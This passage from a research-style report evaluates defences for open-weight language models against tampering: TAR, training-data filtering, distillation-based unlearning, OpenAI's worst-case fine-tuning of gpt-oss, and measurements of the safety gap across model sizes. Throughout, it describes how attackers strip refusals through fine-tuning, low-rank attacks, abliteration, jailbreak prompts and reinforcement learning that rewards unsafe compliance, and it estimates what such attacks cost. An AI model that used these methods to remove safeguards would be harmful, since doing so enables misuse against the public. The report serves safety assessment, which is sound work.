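| The model still refuses after small changes to its weights or internal activity | Changes up to a certain size |
| The model's internal activity on harmful text becomes noise | The patterns that existed when the developer applied the defence |
| The model stays harmless, or becomes useless, after a short simulated attack | Attacks similar to the simulated one |
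| Learning harmful answers damages the model's other abilities | Attacks that don't break this link |

TAR belongs in the third row. The explanation fits it well, but protection can last longer than the simulated attacks. TAR's simulated attacks lasted 64 steps, while its resistance often lasted around 500 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that longer simulations gave longer resistance.

A developer could therefore simulate longer attacks, but the compute required rises quickly. TAR's 750 rounds of 64 steps require 48,000 simulated steps. With attacks of 5,000 steps, the same 750 rounds would require 3.75 million, whereas an attacker would need to run 5,000 steps only once.

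Anticipating the right type of attack is also difficult. In an early version of TAR, attackers who trained first on ordinary text and then on hazardous text raised the score to 58.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of this attack to the training, and the score fell to 29.7%. They present this as proof that developers can patch weaknesses, but developers can do so for an open-weight model only before release.

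To test their explanation, Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences, not including TAR, separately to each of four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned every protected model on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, making three passes through the examples each time. Each of the 72 attacks took 3,375 steps, and they measured harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 at 21 points during each one.

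All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. The defences made practically no difference for one Llama model at the highest learning rate. Its six protected versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one finished at 0.528.

The count of 72 includes any increase, however small, and the smallest was 0.022. One defence, VAA, kept the Zephyr model below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model was much less capable than the original from the start, and nobody knows whether it would have withstood a longer attack. In some other runs the model became more harmful but less capable, so the harmfulness score overstates the attacker's gain.

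In most of the experiment's runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, as it did in the unprotected models. Many of these defences seem to have been weak from the beginning, and only some were strong at first and then weakened. A developer who stopped testing after a few dozen steps could have overestimated either kind.

### The gap between claims and retests

Overstated claims like those made for TAR are common. According to Hossain and colleagues, a review of the field by Casper and colleagues found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defences last several hundred when other researchers test them.

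The two figures don't always measure the same thing, since steps can involve different amounts of text and testers may use different pass marks. But TAR's claim fell from 5,000 steps to 500 while the basic method stayed the same. Part of the reason is how developers test. Tamirisa and colleagues added new attacks to their test set when those attacks broke earlier versions of TAR, and improved the method until it did better. This is a sensible way to build a defence, but it means the final test included attacks the developers had already worked to defeat, and an outside attacker can use different ones.

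A safety case that relies on a tamper-resistant model should therefore include results from independent testers who have the weights, know how the defence works and design attacks specifically against it. Qi and colleagues compare this with the rating of burglary-resistant safes. One such rating certifies only that an expert with a limited set of common tools could not open the safe within 15 minutes.

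The testers need to search over settings and also repeat each attack with different seeds. If a single run succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 20%, an attacker who tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who runs the attack five times and fails each time learns little, because a success rate as high as 45% would still produce that result one time in 20. To rule out a success rate above 5% with the same confidence, the tester would need 59 failures in a row. The safety case should report the attacker's best result from all these runs rather than the average.

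Retesting should also cover several kinds of tampering. Low-rank fine-tuning defeated TAR, although many full fine-tuning attacks had failed, and TamperBench found no single attack that was the worst for every model. Tamirisa and colleagues considered only fine-tuning, so their results don't show how well TAR would resist someone deleting weights or directly altering the model's internal activity.

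Tests should set a minimum for general ability both before and after the attack, or a developer could pass by wrecking the model. TamperBench's 90% rule excludes models too damaged by the attack to help anyone, but it can be too strict. Hossain and colleagues found more harmful versions of some models when they allowed a loss of 20%. Someone who wants help with a single subject may not care what else the model forgets, so testers should report results for more than one minimum.

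The safety case needs a margin between the budget the developer tested and the budget it assumes attackers have. TAR's history suggests that, for a developer relying on its own tests, the tested budget should be at least ten times the assumed one. Resistance to 5,000 fine-tuning steps would then support a claim about attackers limited to 500. A company that sells fine-tuning can enforce such a limit if it also stops customers from combining several jobs.

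Nobody can enforce a limit on fine-tuning steps on a downloaded model. If the novice from the example misuse safety case can pay for 600 runs of 5,000 steps each, the total is three million steps, and testing with a tenfold margin would take 30 million. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

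## Deep Ignorance: resistance from data the model never saw

TAR and similar defences try to block access to knowledge that a model already has. A developer can instead prevent the model from learning it by removing dangerous material from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, released in August 2025. They trained language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on filtered data, then attacked them with far more fine-tuning than the tampering study had used.

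### How the filter works

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters. Training had two phases, with 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text that included extra science. Among these roughly 500 million documents, the filter had to find the ones on the subjects that WMDP-Bio covers. It has two stages:

1. **Blocklist.** The researchers used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology. They dropped terms that were also common in harmless biology, which left 6,178. A program then searches every document for these terms. More than 90% of documents pass at this stage and go straight into the training data.
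2. **Classifier.** A smaller model, trained on labelled examples, scores each document that contains two or more of the terms. The pipeline removes a document if any part of it scores above about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so slight suspicion is enough.

In tests, the blocklist alone caught 98% of the relevant documents, but around half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

The "strong" filter uses only the blocklist and removes 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The "weak" filter is the same in the first phase but adds the classifier in the second, where it removes 4.96%. Running both stages on all the data would add 0.83% to the compute needed for training. About half of that added compute is used to generate examples for training the classifier, and this amount need not grow with the size of the model.

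### Scores before any attack

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio and on the two stricter versions described earlier. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. Random guessing would score about 25% on all three versions.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP-Bio, guessable questions removed | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
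| WMDP-Bio, answers scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

Filtering did little or no harm to general ability. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing when they could not compare the answer options, but nine or ten points above guessing when they could. Either the filter missed some of the knowledge, or some questions could still be answered with test-taking tricks after the easiest ones were removed.

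Even the unfiltered model is weak. Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary open-weight model of similar size, scores higher, at 72.4% on the full test. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep a weak model ignorant of the removed material, but a more capable model might work out more of that material from the biology left in the training data.

### Ten thousand steps

For the main attack, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the hazardous biology papers that accompany WMDP. They went through the collection twice, in about 10,000 gradient steps and 305 million tokens. Two of the four runs trained all the parameters, and the other two used low-rank fine-tuning. The collection includes papers that experts used to write the test questions, so the attacker had close to ideal training data.

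For comparison, Deep Ignorance applied two defences to the unfiltered model after training. One was circuit breaking, which the tampering study called representation rerouting, and the other combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning better than the unfiltered model did with either defence.

A second experiment fine-tuned the models only on Wikipedia text, which contains almost nothing an attacker would need. This fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' biology scores.

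The Wikipedia result helps explain why ignorance lasts longer than suppression. If a model still has the knowledge, the attacker only has to undo whatever hides it, and almost any training may do that. A model that never learned the knowledge has nothing to uncover, and learning some facts helps it little with others, as in Deeb and Roger's control test. The attacker therefore has to supply each piece of knowledge the model lacks, and the work grows with the amount needed.

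The result has exceptions. Attacks on the models' internal activity were surprisingly effective against filtered models on multiple-choice questions, though not when the models had to judge each answer separately. Circuit breaking also resisted prompts containing 16 worked examples better than filtering did. Combining the two defences improved resistance to both kinds of attack.

### Is filtering ten times better?

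O'Brien and colleagues say that filtering beats defences added after training by more than an order of magnitude, because their filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning and earlier defences had withstood a few hundred at most. They also compare the size of their attack with those in earlier studies. The last column below multiplies the maximum number of steps by the largest batch size, which gives an upper limit on the number of examples processed in one run.

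| Study | Most steps | Largest batch | Steps × batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Deeb and Roger | 1,570 | 4 | 6,280 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues (TAR) | 500 | 128 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues (retest of TAR) | 1,000 | 64 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 |

These figures measure how hard each team attacked, not how long each defence lasted. The *Deep Ignorance* attack took 20 times as many steps as the TAR developers' own attacks, but used only 2.5 times as many examples as the largest attacks on TAR. O'Brien and colleagues did not run TAR on their models because it takes a lot of compute and is hard to get right. Their direct evidence for the tenfold advantage is the comparison with circuit breaking.

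Resisting "up to" 10,000 steps of fine-tuning also doesn't mean that the models still lacked the filtered knowledge at step 10,000. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes the same result as the amount of fine-tuning needed to recover the lost performance. A developer citing the study should treat 10,000 steps as roughly where the protection ends.

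Later experiments suggest that the advantage depends heavily on how the developer filters. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make a filtered model predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. The attacker needed only 1.5 times as much text as against the unlearning method RMU when whole documents had been removed, but 13 times as much when individual medical words and phrases had been replaced with a placeholder.

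One likely reason is that medical passages appear in documents about other things, so a filter that judges whole documents misses many of them. Medicine is also a much broader subject than the biology in WMDP. And predicting medical text is easier than answering questions about it, since a model can improve partly by learning how medical papers are written.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that removing documents gave even weaker protection. They removed the most medical fifth of the training data. Their largest model, with about one billion parameters, caught up with an unfiltered model after training on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly three times the text in the 64-passage attack.

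They then took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical text after every 50 ordinary training steps, which made the model worse at predicting that text. An attacker then needed about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The loss on general text barely changed, though the model did somewhat worse on biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues had tried adding documents full of false biology to the training data and found no convincing benefit.

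### Does the protection grow with the model?

The three 2026 studies all used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance* did, so none replicates its results at a larger scale, but they show how the effect of filtering changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that filtering suppresses a subject more effectively in larger models. Their 1.8-billion-parameter model, trained on data with medical words removed, was no better at medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

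Resistance to fine-tuning doesn't clearly follow the same trend. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the amount of text needed to undo document filtering fell slightly as models grew, from 130,000 tokens to 100,000. With the added suppression, the amount rose with model size, from 390,000 tokens to 2.1 million.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI Security Institute, studied models trained on protein sequences. Such models can help biologists design proteins, and developers often release the weights. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse at predicting viral sequences but left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost ability. The computing required rose steeply with model size, but it cost less than $80 even for the largest model, which had three billion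 parameters.

That price doesn't include the cost of obtaining data, because the protein data is public. For a language model, this cost could be substantial. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the effect of the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost under $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable texts. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 making the WMDP datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good training material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expert effort, but nobody has measured this for truly dangerous material.

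### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one

Filtering has to happen before training, so it is little help to a developer with a finished model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to get similar protection afterwards. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method, then trains a new, randomly initialized model to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. Developers already use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper models.

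To show why the random start matters, the researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then adjusted the bilingual model until its outputs on both English and Korean text were almost identical to those of the English-only model. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster. A new, randomly initialized model trained to imitate the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The knowledge had survived in the bilingual model's parameters without affecting its outputs, so the new model could not copy it.

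They repeated the experiment with real unlearning methods instead of perfect imitation, and added a second task in which the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. In some cases the distilled models resisted relearning nearly as well as models trained on perfectly filtered data. The result depended on the unlearning method. RMU separated the two kinds of arithmetic poorly, and distillation after it gave less protection.

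Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tested a cheaper method called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged parameters are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. More damage gives more protection but takes longer to repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched perfect filtering on the small tasks with 60–80% of the computing, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

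UNDO did less well on hazardous knowledge. The researchers applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, with α at 0.25 and no noise. It slowed relearning of WMDP material but lowered general-knowledge scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect the cause was too little repair training, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. Nobody has yet shown that UNDO closely matches filtering for a large model and a dangerous subject.

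Distillation could also help with Fabien Roger's worry about hidden passwords. If the password never appears in the text used for distillation, the new model should have no chance to learn what the password unlocks. Lee and colleagues did not test this.

### When the user supplies the documents

A model trained without data on a subject can still use information about it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used 1,000 abstracts of papers on hazardous biology to write questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but easy with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences held up when the models were fine-tuned and then given the same test.

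Filtered models are a problem for the bound premise, that fine-tuning is a harsher test than prompting. Fine-tuning a filtered model on 64 passages may teach it very little, while one prompt containing the right paper gives it the answer. A developer who relies on filtering therefore has to deal separately with documents users paste in and web search.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the documents could simply read them, so the model may add little. This is convincing when a paper's abstract answers the question, but less so when a novice wants a model to explain a difficult paper, combine it with others and work out why an experiment failed. Their test doesn't measure that kind of help.

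The developer of a closed-weight model could use this weakness by connecting the filtered model to a database of sensitive research only for verified scientists. With an open-weight model, anyone can add the documents.

### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering seems to work much better for some harms than for others. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another project, one of them trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to make harmful by fine-tuning, and it was easier to manipulate with prompts full of examples.

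The explanation in Deep Ignorance is that a technical subject consists of precise facts found in a small share of documents, and a model that never sees those documents can't reconstruct the facts. Toxicity and willingness to help with crimes are tendencies that require no rare information. A model can learn to be insulting from a handful of examples because it already knows the words. Some exposure to toxic text may even help a model recognise and avoid it.

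Rathi and Radford found that how a developer filters training data also affects later refusal training. They taught their models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained on data with medical words removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary ones. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused both kinds at similar rates. A developer who wants a model to be ignorant of a subject and also to decline questions about it would need to test for both the ignorance and the refusals.

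In a safety case, filtering is therefore a reasonable defence against help with virology but a poor one against harassment or fraud. Cybersecurity is harder to classify, because much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming that the developer wants the model to know.

### OpenAI's comparison

OpenAI reported a less encouraging result for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) say that the company reused GPT-4o's filters for weapons-related material and cut several biology datasets by about half. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, and did the same with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not had the same cut. The two models scored similarly on biology tests, and the researchers concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect.

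This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset doesn't necessarily remove a subject. If several papers explain the same technique, a model can learn it from those that remain. The comparison also involves two different models, whereas O'Brien and colleagues changed only the data and kept the design and amount of training the same. Wallace and colleagues don't say which datasets OpenAI cut, how much hazardous material the older filters caught, or whether o4-mini's training data had been through those filters too.

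The result is still a useful warning that a developer shows very little by writing "we filtered the training data" in a safety case. Readers also need to know how much of the material the filter missed and how the model compares with an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered data.

### What ignorance adds to each claim

For a closed-weight model, good filtering would make the absolute claim much stronger. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 600 times as many steps and 9,000 times as much text as the small attacks in the tampering study. If a model still scores below the pass mark after even a fraction of that training, a user limited to ordinary prompts is unlikely to find knowledge that the fine-tuning failed to bring out.

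The developer could also explain the good result without relying on the test. Unlike a TAR model, a filtered model learns normally, and the developer can point to what it left out of the training data.

The claim still depends on limits on access, because a customer who buys fine-tuning could teach the model the missing subject. The attack used about 150 million tokens of distinct text, most of which would fit in a single file at Microsoft's 512-megabyte limit. The provider would have to set a much lower limit or screen files for the material it filtered out of the training data.

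For an open-weight model, filtering raises the cost of misuse, but only the first successful attacker has to pay all of it. If collecting the texts costs *D*, the training costs *C*, and *n* people use the resulting model, the average cost is

$$\text{cost per attacker} = \frac{D + C}{n}$$

Suppose the texts cost $50,000, an invented figure, and the training costs $50. A single attacker pays $50,050, which is above the $30,000 limit for a novice in the example misuse safety case. If 200 people share the result, the average cost is about $250 per person. The first attacker's cost could also fall, because computing may get cheaper and someone may publish a better collection of texts.

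Many attackers would not need to train the missing knowledge into a filtered model, because they can download an unfiltered one, such as the Llama model that already scores 72.4% on WMDP-Bio. Filtering an open-weight model's training data makes the most difference when that model is much more capable than the alternatives, because attackers then have a reason to do the extra training.

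## gpt-oss: an open release judged by comparison

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, with a paper by Wallace and colleagues. They tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could through fine-tuning, then compared the result with existing models. The paper is the most detailed public example of a developer using fine-tuning to support a comparative claim.

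### Why OpenAI attacked its own model

Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues object that these figures cover only the model as released, which a determined attacker will modify. People had already published uncensored versions of many open models, and OpenAI would have no good way to intervene after releasing the weights. The company therefore focused more than in its earlier releases on how much harm the model would add beyond what existing technology already allows.

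An attacker could train the model to stop refusing, or go further and train it in a dangerous subject. A company that trains the model for ordinary biology or security work could strengthen the same dangerous abilities by accident.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect relevant data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, over 30 times the limit for a novice in the example misuse safety case. They assumed that this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

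OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss mainly with reinforcement learning. The first stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate almost to zero while preserving its general ability. OpenAI then trained two versions to perform as well as possible, one in biology, with access to a web browser, and the other in hacking, using puzzles from security competitions. It has not released either version.

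### What the worst-case versions could do

For biology, the open-weight comparison models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese companies. Wallace and colleagues also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently based on DeepSeek R1, to estimate how much a browser would help an open model. The closed comparison model was a version of OpenAI's o3 trained not to refuse.

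The table compares the biology version of gpt-oss with them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran the tests in the last row with OpenAI.

| Test | What it measures | Expert mark | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
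| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions about know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Lower | Significantly above its rivals |
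| Four SecureBio tests, on average | Virology, molecular biology and work with pathogens | – | About level | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser; Kimi K2 and Qwen3 not tested |

The first row shows why OpenAI did not rely on the released model's scores. That model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the trained version outscored the experts. On ProtocolQA, however, no model reached the median expert's score of 42%, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

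Training made much less difference to hacking ability. The trained version did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could break into any of five simulated computer networks without hints. Other ways of improving the model's performance added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional-level puzzles would take 367 attempts per puzzle. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

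Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might be slightly more capable in biology than the open models already available, but that it "does not substantially advance the frontier". The paper's closing section uses "significantly" instead of "substantially", and neither word is quantified. The researchers add that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

### The argument in steps

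The case for the release depends on five premises:

1. Attackers will remove the refusals and may train the model further.
2. OpenAI's training brought out about as much dangerous ability as these attackers could.
3. Differences in test scores reflect differences in how much a model would help someone cause harm.
4. The trained gpt-oss scores below o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High level of danger.
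5. The trained gpt-oss scores about the same as open models that anyone can already download, or slightly better.
6. **Conclusion.** Releasing gpt-oss adds little to the existing risk.

High is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without the model.

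Events soon confirmed the first premise. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals appeared after the release. The other premises need more examination.

### Could attackers do more than OpenAI did?

Few attackers have OpenAI's training software, its staff or a million dollars to spend on computing. Wallace and colleagues also had many copies of the model answer each biology question and took the most common answer, but this did not improve the scores. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the tests and concluded that even this training had not brought gpt-oss to the High level in biology or hacking.

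Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using the browser. This is partly reassuring, because it suggests that the more expensive part of the training added relatively little. But it also means that someone with a modest budget could get much of the improvement in OpenAI's worst case by downloading an uncensored copy and connecting it to a search tool.

The researchers acknowledge that a better-prepared attacker might do more. Their training data was small and covered only some of the relevant skills, and they used simple tools. They also did not try to restore the material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, though restoring it might have helped more than reinforcement learning.

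Attackers also have more time. The outside reviewers could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, but people can keep improving the released weights for years, with methods nobody had in 2025. The second premise is therefore fairly strong for the months around the release and weaker after that.

A well-funded biology company could retrain gpt-oss for legitimate research and publish the new weights. An attacker could then get around the assumed budget by starting from the company's model instead of paying for the training. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method and notes that this possibility fell outside the assumptions it was asked to consider.

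### Do the tests track real harm?

Most of the biology tests are harmless substitutes for steps where an attacker might get stuck. A model that finds the mistake in a written procedure may help someone whose experiment has failed, but that person still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. None of the tests measured what novices could do with the model.

TroubleshootingBench is probably the most realistic of OpenAI's own tests. Scientists wrote down laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online, so a model can't answer the questions by looking up the original text. They wrote three questions for each procedure. Each question describes the result of an experiment in which a step went wrong, and the model has to identify the mistake. OpenAI kept 52 procedures, for a total of 156 questions.

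It is also the test on which gpt-oss most clearly outperformed other open models, both before and after the extra training. If this kind of troubleshooting is what holds novices back, the release may have added more risk than the overall comparison suggests. One test isn't enough to establish that, and gpt-oss did not have a similar lead on the other three.

Wallace and colleagues say that the ranking of the models depends on the test and that some margins of error are several percentage points wide. A model can also be more useful to an attacker than its score suggests, for instance because it is easier to run or fine-tune. It can be less useful if it makes mistakes, which a novice might not notice. Without a browser, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. But OpenAI compares that figure with 75% for o4-mini, a closed model,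 so it doesn't show whether gpt-oss is less reliable than other open models.

### Guarded and freely available comparison models

To decide whether a release adds risk, a developer has to compare the new model with what attackers can already use. Let *s*(*m*) be the amount of help an attacker can get from model *m* with the access they really have, and let *B* be the set of existing models. The help that a release adds is then

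$$\Delta = \max\!\big(0,\; s(\text{new}) - \max_{b \in B} s(b)\big)$$

In an example with invented scores, an existing open model scores 60 once someone removes its refusals, and a new open model scores 65. A closed model scores 80 in its developer's laboratory, but its safeguards limit attackers to 30 points' worth of help. Before the release, attackers' best option was the open model at 60, so the new model adds 5 points. The closed model's 80 doesn't count because no attacker can get that much help from it.

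If the older open model had not existed, the attackers' best option would have been the guarded closed model at 30, and the release would have added 35 points. The new model would still have scored 15 points below the closed model in the laboratory. A release can therefore score below a guarded closed model in the laboratory and still add a great deal of risk. Matching a freely available open model is much better evidence for the comparative claim, because attackers could have downloaded that model instead.

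The biology tests used a version of o3 that never refused and that ordinary customers could not use. Wallace and colleagues treated its score as an upper limit on what an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. But an upper limit is the wrong baseline because it makes the new model's contribution look smaller. To count o3 at its full score, OpenAI would have to argue that its safeguards don't work. It would also have to explain why attackers would keep that access, since OpenAI can fix the safeguards or withdraw o3 but can't withdraw gpt-oss.

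In the hacking comparison, Wallace and colleagues tested the ordinary version of o3, because it refused only 0.7% of the time. This comes closer to what attackers could use, since o3's customers could get similar help with such puzzles, at least until OpenAI noticed and closed their accounts. But o3 was the only comparison model in these tests, so they don't show how gpt-oss compares with other open models.

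Premise 4 is more useful for an absolute claim. If o3 is below the High level even when it never refuses, and gpt-oss is weaker than o3, then gpt-oss is probably below that level too. But the margin was small, since o3 had already exceeded the experts in three of four biology tests and METR describes it as close to the High threshold. On SecureBio's tests, gpt-oss matched o3. OpenAI was already treating another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

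DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking belong in the baseline because anyone could download them and remove their refusals. Wallace and colleagues got around these refusals on the Gryphon questions with jailbreak prompts and repeated attempts. They did not fine-tune these models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so the models' scores probably understate what attackers could get from them.

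This unequal effort makes the comparison more conservative, because gpt-oss's lead would probably have shrunk if OpenAI had given the rival models the same training. The opposite imbalance would be more worrying, since a developer could make any new model look harmless by fine-tuning the old ones harder.

The comparison also depended on when it was made. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during testing, and OpenAI says those models' results confirmed that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, it would have compared the same model with a weaker baseline. Petropoulos and colleagues call this kind of comparison a moving target, which is a bigger problem over many releases than for a single one.

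The evidence for premise 5 is therefore fairly good. gpt-oss was near the level of existing open models on most of the tests, but ahead on TroubleshootingBench and SecureBio's tests. These results fit the conclusion's cautious wording (the model may add a little) better than a claim that it adds nothing.

### What the outside reviewers changed

Before the release, OpenAI showed its method to METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as urgent.

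Some changes affected the evidence directly. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected the test and reran all the models. OpenAI also added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures, replaced an outdated virology test, reported more clearly how much of the improvement came from removing refusals, and stated what resources it assumed an attacker would have.

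METR made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI counts nine of these as adopted, but the totals in METR's table add up to eight. The more serious disagreement is about the High level, for which METR wanted clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it judges the evidence as a whole. It later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them, so outsiders can't check whether o3 was below High, or how far below.

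The review was also limited to how OpenAI tried to bring out dangerous abilities, and METR did not judge whether the company should release the weights. The draft it received described results for o4-mini, not gpt-oss. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper, though it says its conclusions did not change.

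Petropoulos and colleagues complain that OpenAI made its decision without external oversight. They overlook the reviewers' influence on the tests, but they are right about the decision itself, because the reviewers could only advise.

After the release, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) independently attacked the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, and found several ways to make it misbehave, which they report in *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More*. They did not repeat the malicious fine-tuning of the larger model, so their results neither confirm nor contradict OpenAI's estimate of the worst case. Anyone with enough computing power could attempt that fine-tuning, because the weights are public.

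### What refusals hide as models grow

gpt-oss is one model, so it can't show how the danger changes with size. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, studied five of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They measured each model before and after removing its refusals, and defined the safety gap as the difference in what they call effective dangerous capabilities:

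$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

Accuracy is the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets right. Compliance is the share of requests it answers from a separate set of 283 asking for help with biological weapons. The researchers multiplied the two because no public test combines realistic dangerous questions with correct answers, and publishing one would be risky.

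The models' refusals were removed in two ways, by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers and by abliteration. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the modified models complied with up to 95%.

Accuracy rose with model size, from around 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Guessing scores 25%, so the smallest model was about 30 points above chance and the largest about 60. Removing the refusals barely changed accuracy, so the larger models already had the knowledge.

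The table shows what these figures imply if every original model complies with 5% of requests and every modified model with 95%. The real rates varied by model.

| Model | Accuracy | With refusals | Without refusals | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Llama, 405 billion | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

A developer who tested only the released versions would see almost no difference between the two models. The measured figure stayed below 0.05 for most of the original models, regardless of size. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter model, which complied more often than the others even before modification. Dombrowski and colleagues found a similar pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

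The measure is rough. A model that knew no biology but answered every request would score 0.25, because it would guess a quarter of the questions correctly. A model might also handle WMDP's harmless questions better than truly dangerous ones, so the product could overstate the danger. The five Llama models come from three different releases, so they differ in more than size.

Fine-tuning the models to remove their refusals typically lowered the quality of their answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Abliteration, which also removes refusals, hardly affected quality. The researchers could not apply abliteration to the 405-billion-parameter model with their equipment, and they fine-tuned only a compressed version of that model.

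These results support OpenAI's decision to measure gpt-oss without its refusals. Other developers can also afford the first part of OpenAI's method, removing the refusals, because the toolkit is free and can fine-tune models with up to about 300 billion parameters on a single machine with eight high-end graphics processors. Training a model to be as capable as possible in biology takes much more work, but removing its refusals alone would reveal most of what they hide.

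### Which open releases report such tests

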